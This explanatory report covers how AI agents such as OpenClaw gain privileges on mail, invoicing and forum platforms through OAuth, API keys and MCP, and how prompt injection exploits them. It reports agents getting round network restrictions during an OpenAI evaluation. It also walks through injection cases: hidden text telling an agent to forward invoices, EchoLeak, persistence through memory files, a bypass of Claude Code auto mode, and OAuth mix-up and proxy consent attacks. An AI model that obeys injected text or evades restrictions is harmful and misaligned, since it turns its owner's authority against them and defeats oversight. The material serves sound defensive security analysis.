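# Privilege and injection risks when autonomous AI agents connect to third-party platforms

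## How an agent comes to hold privileges on other people's platforms

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, plans and takes actions through tools over many steps. For example, it can open a mailbox, find an email and send a reply rather than only suggest one. To do this, the agent has to connect to a platform, an outside service such as a mail provider, chat network, code host or forum, and it needs privileges there. A privilege is an action that a system will let the agent carry out. Agents usually get privileges by presenting a credential, a secret such as a password that proves to the platform who is asking.

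The security problem comes from combining an agent's credentials with what it reads. Mailboxes, chat channels and forums contain a lot of text from people unknown to the agent's owner (the person or organisation that sets it up and on whose behalf it acts). The language model behind the agent also takes its instructions as text, so a stranger whose text reaches the agent may be able to steer it and use whatever access its credentials give.

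### Setting up an assistant

Suppose Ruth, a freelance translator, wants an assistant to handle her correspondence. She installs an agent program on her laptop and buys access to a language model. To give the agent orders from her phone, she creates a bot account on a chat network. The network generates a secret for the bot, which she copies into the agent's settings. The agent now receives whatever she sends the bot.

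Ruth could give the agent her mail password, but then it could do everything she can do, including changing the password. OAuth avoids this by letting a user authorize a program to act on their account at another service without sharing a password. The agent program sends Ruth's browser to a page at the mail provider, where she logs in and sees the permissions the program is requesting, such as reading and sending mail. Once she agrees, the provider issues an access token, a credential for a limited purpose and often a limited time. The token's scope is the list of actions it permits. The program stores the token on the laptop and attaches it to each request, and the provider checks that the request falls within the scope.

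An access token often expires after an hour or so, but the connection can last for months. Providers commonly issue a longer-lived credential, called a refresh token, alongside the access token, and the program uses it to fetch new access tokens without asking Ruth again. Ruth can end the connection at the mail provider, on the settings page that shows which programs have access to her account, even if someone has stolen the laptop.

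Scopes can be quite narrow. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents in a live laboratory, gives the example of an owner who grants an agent read-only access to a Google Calendar. But the scopes in common use specify the kind of action, not its purpose. Ruth has no option that limits her agent to answering clients about translations, so a token that lets it send mail also lets it send her tax return to a stranger.

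Ruth's invoicing service offers no OAuth connection, so she uses an API key. (An API, or application programming interface, is the part of a service that other programs use.) She creates the key, a long random string, on the service's website and pastes it into the agent's settings. Some services let customers restrict what a key can do, but many keys give access to nearly the whole account and have no expiry date. To revoke the key, Ruth deletes it on the service's website, and any other programs that use the same key lose their connection too. Many connections that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, also use access tokens and API keys.

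Finally, Ruth tells the assistant to join a translators' forum and watch for job offers. The agent fills in the sign-up form, makes up a password, and follows the link in the confirmation message sent to the mailbox. The password is stored wherever the agent happened to save it, perhaps in a file of notes, and not in a settings page. It lets the agent do whatever an ordinary member can, such as post and send private messages, for as long as the account exists. Revoking this access is awkward because the forum has no record of Ruth. She has to find the password in the notes and close the account, or convince a moderator that the account is hers.

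The forum step is the least realistic part of the story, at least for early 2026. Shapira and colleagues encouraged their agents to open their own ProtonMail email accounts, but the agents needed a great deal of human help. Occasionally an agent completed an entire email set-up alone, over several hours.

### Whose authority the agent uses

The agent acts as Ruth in both the mailbox and the invoicing service. A client who gets a message sees her name and address and cannot tell that software wrote it, even if the provider logs which program used the token.

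The agent acts under its own account on the forum, so other members see it as a separate participant. If things go wrong, Ruth can close that account without losing her mailbox. The chat bot also has its own account, though it mainly relays Ruth's orders.

The agent also acts with the rights of the machine it runs on, which no platform issues. An operating system generally lets a program do whatever the user who started it may do. An agent on Ruth's laptop can therefore read her files, run commands and open a browser in which she is still logged in to her bank. Shapira and colleagues write that OpenClaw, the open-source agent they tested, can by default reach all local files, credentials and services on a personal machine.

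These machine rights make the limits on Ruth's tokens much weaker than they look. If she had given the agent read-only access to her mail, the provider would enforce that limit only on requests that carry the token. The agent could still open a browser window in which Ruth is already logged in, where the limit doesn't apply. Employers face a similar problem. ClawBeat's *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), a machine-written summary of an article in The Hacker News, describes employees who connect personal agents to company systems, often without approval. These agents get in through OAuth consent, API keys, passwords saved in a browser that the agent manages, and whatever the employee's computer can access. An IT department can look up and cancel an OAuth consent, but it has no comparable list of saved passwords.

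One remedy is to run the agent on a separate machine. Shapira and colleagues put each of their agents on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer on a rented server, so that the agent could reach only the services someone had deliberately connected. This is a form of sandbox, an enclosure that limits which files, networks and programs the agent's code can reach. The sandbox doesn't restrict what the agent does on connected services, so an agent with a token for Ruth's mailbox can still send mail as Ruth.

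### The agent loop

Suppose Ruth asks over chat whether the museum has replied about its catalogue. The agent program assembles a text for the model, called the context, which contains her standing instructions, notes from earlier conversations, descriptions of the available tools, the recent exchange and her new question. The model can use only this context and what it learned in training. The running conversation, with its context and tools, is called an agent session.

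The model outputs more text. If that text has the form of a tool call, such as a search of the mailbox for the word "museum", the program runs the search with Ruth's access token and adds the result to the context. Then it runs the model again on the longer text. The next output might be a call to open one of the messages. The loop continues until the model produces an ordinary answer, which the program sends to Ruth.

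Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, describe the loop as a repeating sequence of thought, action and observation. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, split it more finely, into perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning, and add that real agents needn't follow the five stages strictly. For security purposes a cruder description is enough. Let $c_t$ be the context at step $t$, $a_t$ the model's output and $o_t$ the result of the tool call. Then

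$$c_{t+1} = c_t \,\|\, a_t \,\|\, o_t$$

where $\|$ means "followed by", and the model produces $a_{t+1}$ from the whole of $c_{t+1}$.

In Ruth's case, $o_t$ includes an email that somebody else wrote. The email is in the same context as her instructions, and the agent's next action depends on both. Agent software usually labels which text is the user's message and which is a tool's result, and developers train models to give these labels weight. But the labels are themselves text that the model takes into account, so they don't block it from acting on a sentence in the email the way the mail provider's scope check blocks a request that the token doesn't cover.

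Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker may send it directly to the agent, for example in a chat channel that the agent answers. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in content that the agent reads for a task. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) lists webpages, retrieved documents, emails and tool outputs among the possible carriers. Ruth, for example, could receive a request for a quotation with an extra paragraph, in white text on a white background, telling any assistant that reads it to forward last month's invoices to a certain address. Ruth would see only the request, but the agent program would typically pass the whole text to the model.

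If the model follows the instructions in that paragraph, the program makes the request with a genuine token, for an action the scope permits, so the request looks normal to the mail provider. The owner does not have to click on anything. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Microsoft has since patched, in which an incoming email could lead the assistant to expose sensitive data without any action by the user.

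### OpenClaw

Much of the evidence about these risks concerns OpenClaw, which the developer Peter Steinberger created. According to the United Nations University article *The Lobster in the Machine*, it came out in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot after trademark pressure, and then took its present name. Owners run it on their own computer or a rented server and choose which company's language model it uses.

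The agent software is built around the gateway, a program that passes messages between chat channels, the model and the agent's tools. *Core Concepts*, a page in an unofficial guide to the software, describes the gateway as one long-running process that also holds the sessions, the agent loop and the scheduler. The channels include WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage. Messages from these channels go through the gateway into a session, and replies return the same way. Jin and colleagues consider this design useful but risky because the same program controls who may connect and where each message goes.

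Owners extend the agent by installing skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that add an ability. In OpenClaw, a skill normally includes a text file that describes its purpose to the model. Anyone can write a skill, and there is a public marketplace for them, ClawHub. An owner who installs a stranger's skill therefore deliberately puts that stranger's text into the agent's context.

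The agent's personality, operating instructions and memory are also text files. Shapira and colleagues, who ran the software for two weeks, report that OpenClaw places the instruction files in the model's context on every turn and keeps long-term memory in one file and daily logs in others. Wang and colleagues describe the memory as a set of databases, but *Agents of Chaos* gives the file names, and *Architecture Overview*, from the same unofficial guide, also describes memory as readable text. According to the guide, the credentials are in a folder on the owner's disk. The main security concern is that the agent can edit all of its instruction and memory files, including its own operating instructions. An injected sentence that gets into one of them can reappear in later sessions, long after the email that carried it is gone.

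OpenClaw also starts itself on a timer, a feature its developers call the heartbeat. In early 2026 the gateway ran the agent every 30 minutes by default, with a standing prompt to read a checklist file, follow it strictly and report anything that needed attention. As of May 2026, OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* documentation still listed an interval of 30 minutes, or an hour for owners who signed in to Anthropic's models with an account token. A typical checklist item is a quick look through the inbox, so an email can enter the context, and the agent can act on it, while the owner is asleep. In the laboratory, Shapira and colleagues found that scheduled runs often failed to start and that people set off most of what their agents did. Some of those failures were bugs that a later version fixed, so they are not a reliable safeguard.

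OpenClaw's permission model, the rules that decide which actions an agent may take and which need approval, starts out permissive. The developers advise owners to treat incoming messages as untrusted, and by default a stranger who messages the agent privately must wait for the owner's approval. But according to OpenClaw's *Security trust model* (September 2026 version), everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority its owner gave it, and by default the agent runs commands on its host machine without asking for approval. The developers call that default intentional. They support one gateway for a single person or for a team whose members trust one another, and tell people who don't trust one another to run separate gateways.

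OpenClaw's developers say the usual failure is that "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." They advise assuming that outsiders can manipulate the model and limiting in advance what a manipulated model could do. They therefore don't count a successful prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it also gets past a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox, and they close reports of injection alone without action. As a result, a tally of OpenClaw's official security flaws will leave out many cases in which a stranger's text manipulated the model.

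Version 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, turned OpenClaw from a personal tool into one that teams can share. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, lists additions including stronger sandboxing, role-based permissions, approval controls and better handling of secrets, but cautions that these protections are not necessarily on by default. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which condenses a report in The Register, states that the new secrets store doesn't encrypt its contents on disk and that the new sandbox for untrusted code is off by default. Under OpenClaw's trust model, the roles are only guardrails for colleagues, and the developers say explicitly that the roles don't isolate one user from another.

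### How many people use it

Nobody seems to have published a count of active OpenClaw users, and the available figures measure other things. Wang and colleagues report more than 330,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, but a star is only a bookmark. ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026) reports 4.7 million downloads in a single week. Despite the headline, that is not a count of people, because one person can download a package many times and automated systems do so constantly.

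More recent signs point to modest use, especially in companies. Franzen reports that public interest, measured by Google searches, was well below its March peak in August 2026. *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026), a post on the project's own blog, concedes that deployment of persistent agents "remains limited" and that IT departments in most organisations ban platforms like OpenClaw by default. The post announces a product meant to overcome those bans, so Lin has a reason to stress security as the obstacle. The admission of limited deployment is still fairly credible, because a project has much less reason to understate its own adoption.

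Meta's personal agent, Muse, was heavily inspired by OpenClaw, as Nat Friedman, who heads Meta Superintelligence Labs, has confirmed. Some of Muse's files, including the one that sets the agent's personality, are nearly identical to OpenClaw's. Muse launched on 8 September 2026 and drew more than 500,000 users in its first week, according to ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Decoder. Findings about OpenClaw may therefore matter to people who have never installed it, though similar files don't prove that Muse grants the same permissions or has the same weaknesses.

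## Why text from a stranger can use an agent's authority: the theory

When Ruth's agent forwards her invoices on a stranger's instructions, the stranger uses her authority without stealing a credential. This kind of failure is older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gave it its name and describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

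### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX, where it also kept a file of statistics on which language features people used. The operators therefore gave it permission to write to files in SYSX. The directory also held the company's billing records.

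One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked whether the compiler had permission to write to SYSX. The compiler had permission, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy finds problems with all the obvious repairs. The compiler can't refuse file names in other directories, because customers have good reasons to use them. It can't refuse everything in SYSX, because some people have legitimate access there. Blocking only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to specify whether it was using its own authority or the customer's, but some programs needed more than two authorities.

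Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler "serves two masters". It carries authority from both the customer who runs it and the operators who licensed it, and it originally had no way to specify which authority to use. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on behalf of a person who lacks that authority.

The University of Texas lecture *Confused Deputy* attributes the compiler's problem to too much ambient authority, which is permission that applies to every request a program makes, whatever prompted the request. The alternative is a capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and authorizes its holder to use it. The lecture's example is a file descriptor, a handle to one open file. A customer would pass the compiler a capability to the output file instead of the file's name. A customer with no capability to the billing file could not pass one,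 and the compiler would use its own capability to the statistics file only for statistics.

### From the compiler to the agent

Ruth's agent has the same problem as the compiler, because its mail token works for any request to send mail, whether Ruth or a stranger prompted it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Hardy's customer could influence only a file name, because the compiler's code fixed what it would do with that name, but text that reaches an agent can influence which tool it uses as well as what it passes to that tool. David C therefore tells designers to plan for the worst that could happen if the attacker had the tools directly.

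This difference limits how much capabilities can help. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends them for agents, but if an agent holds one capability for the museum's email thread and another for the invoices, a stranger's text could still get the model to use the wrong one. The protection comes from keeping the invoice capability out of the agent session, so that Ruth's request to answer the museum gives the agent only the right to reply in that thread.

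David C also recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. An agent reading a stranger's email then couldn't access Ruth's invoices. But it also couldn't check her calendar to tell the stranger when she is free, which is the kind of task she wanted an assistant for.

### What an attacker can reach

Let $P$ be the set of actions that the agent's credentials allow, and $U$ the set that the current task needs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) draws much the same distinction, noting that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorized to do there.

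Suppose Ruth asks her agent to answer the museum's question about a delivery date, and the agent has 12 permitted actions:

- In the mailbox, it can search, read a message, send a message, delete a message and create a forwarding rule.
- In the invoicing service, it can list invoices, create an invoice and change the bank details.
- In the calendar, it can read entries and add one.
- On the laptop, it can read a file and write a file.

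The task needs only two of these, reading a message and sending one. But if an injection takes over the model, the attacker can use all 12. The attacker could change the bank details so that clients pay the wrong person, or create a forwarding rule that keeps copying Ruth's mail after the session ends.

Now suppose the agent program withdraws the other ten actions for the length of the task. This applies least privilege, the principle that a component should have only the permissions its task requires. The attacks on the bank details and the forwarding rule now fail. However, the attacker can still have the agent read a password-reset message and send it to a stranger, because this uses only the two actions the task needs.

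To see why, count tool calls and not just actions. A call is a pair $(a, x)$, where $a$ is an action and $x$ its arguments, such as the recipient and text of a message. If $X(a)$ is the set of arguments that the system accepts for $a$, then with permissions $S$ the attacker can reach

$$R(S) = \{(a, x) : a \in S,\ x \in X(a)\}.$$

Cutting $P$ to $U$ shrinks this set from $R(P)$ to $R(U)$. $R(U)$ still includes reading every message in Ruth's mailbox and sending any text to any address. The program can shrink the set further by limiting the arguments, for example by letting the agent read only the museum's thread and reply only to the museum's address. The agent then can't read the password-reset message. But if someone has hijacked the museum's mail account, an injected paragraph in the thread could still make the agent offer to do the work for half the fee. A rule about addresses can't prevent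 that, because the harm is in the wording of the reply.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that bad data can get into tool arguments even if the agent follows no instructions from outside. For example, an email might state a false new address for the museum's accounts department, which the agent then uses as a fact.

It is also hard to determine $U$. A phone app usually does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs in advance. An agent gets its task in ordinary language, and the task changes as the agent learns more. If a model works out the necessary permissions from a context that includes the stranger's email, the stranger can influence them too.

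$P$ can also be larger than the owner thinks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which agents got around network restrictions while OpenAI was evaluating them with some safeguards turned off. They used a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make outside requests for them. So $P$ has to include whatever the agent can get other programs to do.

### The lethal trifecta

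Working out $P$ and $U$ for every task is a lot of work for someone who only wants help with email. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, offers a shorter test in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out.

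An agent that can load an image from a web address can leak data without sending email. It can put stolen text in the address, and whoever runs the website can read it. A single tool can also supply the whole combination. Ruth's mailbox, for example, contains private messages and text from strangers, and the agent can send email from it.

The request for a quotation contains a hidden paragraph telling the agent to forward last month's invoices. Removing any one element stops this theft but leaves other problems.

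| Element removed | What Ruth changes | Why the theft fails | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | She gives the agent a separate mailbox for new enquiries, with no access to invoices, files or old mail | The agent has no invoices to forward | An injection can make the agent send fraudulent messages in Ruth's name |
| Untrusted content | The agent program passes on only mail from known clients | The stranger's email never enters the context | Someone hijacks a client's account, or a client passes on a hostile document |
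| A way to send data out | The agent writes drafts for Ruth to check and send, and the program blocks its web requests | The model can collect the invoices but not deliver them | An injection can make the agent delete mail, alter files or give Ruth a false summary |

The last row shows a gap in the trifecta. Suppose the hidden paragraph tells the agent to delete every message about an unpaid bill. Stopping data from leaving the mailbox wouldn't help, because the agent can delete the messages without sending anything out. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) widens the third element to include acting on external services. That would cover a change to the bank details in Ruth's invoicing service, but arguably not the deletion of a file on her laptop.

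Agents can cause harm without an attacker. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) describes agents that misunderstand a vague request and delete the wrong files. If Ruth asks her agent to tidy up the museum folder, it might delete the only copy of her translation. Withholding the privilege to delete would prevent this, but filtering strangers' mail wouldn't.

### The Agents Rule of Two

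Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and brings deletion in. The rule concerns three properties:

- [A] The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] The agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] The agent can change state or communicate externally.

Meta advises that an agent have at most two of these within a session until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. If the task requires all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the developer should find another reliable check. Deleting a message changes state, so under this rule an agent that reads strangers' mail and has access to Ruth's mailbox shouldn't delete anything on its own.

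Willison welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) and conceded that the trifecta covers only data theft. A later addition to the post, preserved in a discussion thread, objects that Meta's diagram marks A and C together as safe. For example, Ruth's agent reads strangers' posts on a forum and can reply from her account, so a hostile post could make it insult other members without accessing any private data. Meta could answer that Ruth's account is a sensitive system because her reputation depends on it, but then B would cover almost any account that matters to its owner. In any case, Meta presents the rule as protection against the most severe consequences of injection and as a supplement to least privilege.

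The words "within a session" pose a further difficulty. Meta treats a fresh context window as a new session, which makes sense for an agent that starts with no memory. But an OpenClaw agent can carry an injected sentence between sessions in its memory files. The sentence could get in during a session with no sensitive access and take effect in a later one that has B and C and appears to have no untrusted input. To follow the rule, a developer would have to treat any notes from the earlier session as untrusted too.

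Meta also acknowledges that the rule is a poor fit for background processes, because asking for approval can be disruptive or ineffective. OpenClaw's heartbeat is one such process.

### The case for limits outside the model

The trifecta and the Rule of Two both assume that injection will sometimes succeed. Researchers and companies disagree about how far training can prevent this.

On one view, models cannot reliably separate instructions from data, so something other than the model has to block consequential actions. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model works from a single context that has no equivalent separation.

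Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this into a theorem. A model converts each token, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the embedding is the same whoever wrote the token. Suppose a mechanism inside the model tries to tell trusted from untrusted text by its internal representation. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

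$$P_e^* = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds have identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. With a TV of 0.9, even the best mechanism is wrong 5% of the time. Training also covers only finitely many ways of encoding a message, while attackers can keep inventing new ones. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism within such a model can guarantee that untrusted text affects its control decisions, such as whether to use a tool, only through what the text means.

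The theorem is about guarantees and doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed, so a 5% error in identifying the source of some text doesn't mean that 5% of attacks succeed. The proof also goes from the claim that training doesn't certify the model's behaviour on an unseen encoding to the claim that the model fails on it, which doesn't follow. The argument does support the weaker conclusion that correct behaviour on a finite set of examples can't establish safety against every possible message. Pant and colleagues exempt both policy checks outside the model and architectures that attach a permanent, unforgeable mark to untrusted text.

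In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) give more direct evidence that labels don't separate the two. They measured how models internally represent who is speaking and found that style tends to outweigh the label. A model represents text that sounds like its own reasoning as its own reasoning, even when the label marks the text as the user's.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model as an operating system treats an ordinary program, as something that may misbehave. A separate component, the reference monitor, checks every requested action against an explicit policy before it happens. People can read and analyse the policy, and narrowing it never permits an action it previously ruled out.

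### The case for making failures rare

The opposing view is that training, together with models that screen an agent's actions, can make failures rare enough to accept. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made the boldest such claim. In August 2026 it made auto mode, in which a model assesses proposed actions, the default on most plans for its coding agent, Claude Code. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded in an evaluation Anthropic commissioned, and that an Anthropic employee suggested the announcement could have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta".

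There are good reasons to want the model itself to enforce limits. Limits outside the model block useful actions along with harmful ones, and asking a person to approve everything is a weak safeguard. In a controlled study that Anthropic published, only 13.6% of paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command in the middle of a session. Owners also care about rules such as "don't share anything sensitive", which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes formal policy languages cannot express. Such rules have to be interpreted, and a model may be the best candidate to do it.

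Willison replies that "99% is a failing grade" in security, because attackers look for the remaining 1%. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. This assumes nobody notices the failed attempts. David C recommends monitoring for failed tool calls because attackers will probably need several tries to refine an attack.

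Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, raise a problem for both sides. Suppose an email requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The statement of approval isn't an instruction, so separating instructions from data doesn't settle whether the agent should pay. If the agent never acts on such statements, it will block genuine refunds, but if it always accepts them, it will let forgeries through. Their argument is informal, and it is much weaker if the agent can check the approval in a record the sender can't alter. They also found that a model trained to resist injection sent unauthorized replies more often than the original model, so training against one kind of attack can make other judgements worse.

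### What evidence would count

If attackers can repeatedly beat well-trained models by adapting to them, that supports putting limits outside the model. There is already some evidence that they can. Weeks after the zero result, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode in three or four out of five runs, though Crosley notes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that this sample is too small to give a general success rate. Supporters of outside limits also need to show that the limits hold when the attacker controls the model completely, and that the agent remains useful under them. The OpenAI incident counts against them, although *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes it to gaps in how the limits were built.

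Attack success rates that stay low over months, against independent attackers who can adapt and use methods absent from training, would be evidence for relying on training. Ye and colleagues distinguish a model that ignores a command because it recognizes the text as a webpage from one that ignores a command because the text resembles a known attack. Only the first should cope with new attacks, so measuring what the model internally recognizes would also help.

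Zero successes in 720 attempts is weaker evidence than it sounds. Crosley reports that the evaluation ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If all the attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence, but the limit is closer to 4% if repeated runs of a scenario tend to turn out the same way. Either figure applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

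The acceptable rate of successful injections depends on $P$. Ruth might accept one success in a thousand attempts against an agent that can only draft replies, but not against one that can change the bank details on her invoices.

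## What the connection standards require and leave open

Many agents get their credentials through two standards, OAuth and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which set limits outside the model. *Authorization* (MCP, 28 July 2026) sets out the current MCP rules for protected services. These rules build on OAuth 2.1, a stricter version of OAuth that is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body.

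### An OAuth authorization, step by step

Suppose Ruth's invoicing service, which used to offer only API keys, now runs an MCP server, a program that presents the service's functions to agents as tools. Her agent is connecting to it for the first time. In OAuth's terms, Ruth is the resource owner, her agent program is the client, and the MCP server is the resource server, which holds her invoices and checks tokens. A separate role, the authorization server, issues the tokens. The invoicing company may run its own authorization server or use a login provider's.

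1. The client requests the invoices without a token. The MCP server refuses and gives the address of a document that lists the authorization servers it trusts, so the client doesn't have to guess where to send Ruth.
2. The client gives its client ID, which identifies the agent program. The authorization server uses this to find the program's name, which it will show to Ruth, and its redirect addresses, the only places where it may send the result. This stops an attacker from having the result sent somewhere else.
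3. The client opens Ruth's browser at the authorization server, with a request that states the scope and the MCP server it wants to use. Ruth logs in and consents. The client never sees her password.
4. The authorization server sends the browser to a redirect address with an authorization code.
5. The client sends the code directly to the authorization server and gets an access token in return. The token never passes through the browser, where it would be easier to steal.
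6. The client attaches the token to every call. The MCP server checks that the token is valid, that it is meant for this server and that it covers the action.

The authorization code does pass through the browser, and another program on the laptop might intercept it. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) makes an intercepted code useless. Before opening the browser, the client makes up a random secret $v$ and sends the authorization server only

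$$h = \text{SHA-256}(v),$$

a fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover $v$. To redeem the code, the client has to send $v$ itself, and the authorization server checks that it produces $h$.

The client also has to identify which authorization server sent the code. An agent with many connections deals with many authorization servers, and an attacker may run one of them. In a mix-up attack, the attacker uses that server to trick the client into handing over a code that a legitimate server issued. The July 2026 rules therefore require the client to compare the issuer named in the reply with the one it recorded at the start. However, the rules only recommend that authorization servers name themselves in the reply. If a server doesn't, and hasn't advertised that it will, the client goes ahead without the check.

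The first step is also vulnerable, because the client fetches whatever addresses the MCP server supplies. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a hostile server can list addresses inside the client's own network, including the one where cloud machines get their credentials. It recommends that clients block private addresses.

### A token for one server only

A token's audience is the service it is meant for. Suppose Ruth's calendar and her invoicing service both trust the same login provider, and a criminal takes over the calendar's MCP server. The agent sends that server a token with each request. If the token had no audience, the criminal could present it to the invoicing server, where it would pass as a valid token from the shared login provider.

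To close this route, MCP requires the client to name the intended server both when it requests authorization and when it requests the token, and it requires the server to reject any token issued for another service. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) emphasizes this rule more than any other step and describes audience confusion as the default result when a token isn't bound to its intended server. The protection still depends on the authorization server acting on the name the client sends.

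An MCP server often needs to call another system. The invoicing company's MCP server, for example, might get its data from the company's older API. It must not forward the agent's token to that API, a practice known as token passthrough. It must act as a client itself and obtain a separate token. If it forwarded the agent's token, the API's logs could attribute the request to the wrong program, and someone with a stolen token could use the MCP server to take data.

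These rules have two large exemptions. Authorization is optional in MCP, so a server that lets anyone connect can still conform to the standard. The OAuth rules apply only to servers that agents reach over the web. An MCP server that runs on Ruth's laptop and exchanges text directly with the agent program should take its credentials from the program's environment, which in practice often means an API key in a settings file.

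### Registering unknown programs

The developer of Ruth's agent program and the invoicing company may never have heard of each other, which makes it hard for the authorization server to recognize the client ID. *Let's fix OAuth in MCP* (Parecki, 2025) compares this to email, where Mozilla can't register its Thunderbird mail program with every mail server.

One solution is dynamic client registration, which lets a program register itself by sending its details to the authorization server. Parecki doubted that most commercial services would open their main APIs to this, because a program could then register without any link to a developer's account. *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025) adds that authorization servers would have to store an unlimited number of registrations and trust whatever each program stated about itself.

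One proposal is to use a web address as the client ID. The developer publishes a short metadata document at that address with the program's name and redirect addresses, and the authorization server fetches it. The platform can then accept every such program or only those from domains it trusts. Under Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), a client should use an existing registration if it has one, then a metadata document, and dynamic registration only as a fallback.

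The document shows which domain vouches for a program, but not whether the program on Ruth's laptop is genuine. Desktop programs usually receive their authorization code at a local address on the same machine, so malware there could present the genuine program's client ID and listen at that address. Ruth would still see the genuine program's name on the consent page. Carleton and Parecki acknowledge this risk but leave a full solution outside their proposal. Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* requires authorization servers to display the redirect address's host name clearly, and recommends an extra warning when a program has only local redirect addresses.

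### How the rules changed

MCP had no authorization framework when Anthropic released it in November 2024. According to *AI Agent Trust & Governance* (2026), the design assumed that a developer would be at the machine to approve actions.

The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol introduced OAuth 2.1 for remote servers and made PKCE compulsory, but it did not require tokens to be restricted to the server they were meant for. It allowed a separate authorization server in principle, but clients had to look for the login details at the MCP server's own web address. Parecki pointed out that this effectively forced the MCP server to issue tokens as well, and wanted it to publish the address of its authorization server instead. Parecki also wanted tokens to work only at the MCP server, because otherwise they might also give access to the company's ordinary API.

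The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol made the MCP server a resource server, required clients to name the intended audience of each token they request, and banned token passthrough. The November 2025 revision made metadata documents the preferred way to identify unknown clients. It also required clients to stop if an authorization server didn't advertise support for PKCE, and set out how a client should request more scopes when it needs them.

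The July 2026 revision added the issuer check. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), it also bars clients from reusing one authorization server's registration at another, and it deprecates dynamic registration. Dynamic registration can be removed no earlier than 28 July 2027, according to the protocol's register of deprecated features (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so both registration methods will coexist for some time.

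*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) notes that the latest changes introduce no fundamentally new ideas and apply established OAuth practice to agents. Security engineers' years of experience with these mechanisms are reassuring, but the mechanisms come from a setting in which the program requesting access did what its code specified.

### A confused deputy that the standard can fix

MCP's security guidance describes a confused deputy flaw in proxy servers, which connect agents to another company's API. Suppose Ruth uses a proxy that gives agents access to her mail provider. Many agent programs use the proxy, but the proxy uses a single client ID with the mail provider.

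Ruth connects her agent through the proxy and consents at the mail provider, which leaves a cookie in her browser recording that she approved the proxy. An attacker then registers their own program with the proxy, with a redirect address they control, and sends Ruth a link that starts an authorization for that program. If she clicks it, the mail provider recognizes the cookie and the proxy's client ID and skips the consent page. The proxy then sends an authorization code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use Ruth's mailbox through the proxy.

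PKCE doesn't help here, because the attacker's program started the authorization and so knows the secret. The audience check doesn't help either, because the token is meant for the proxy.

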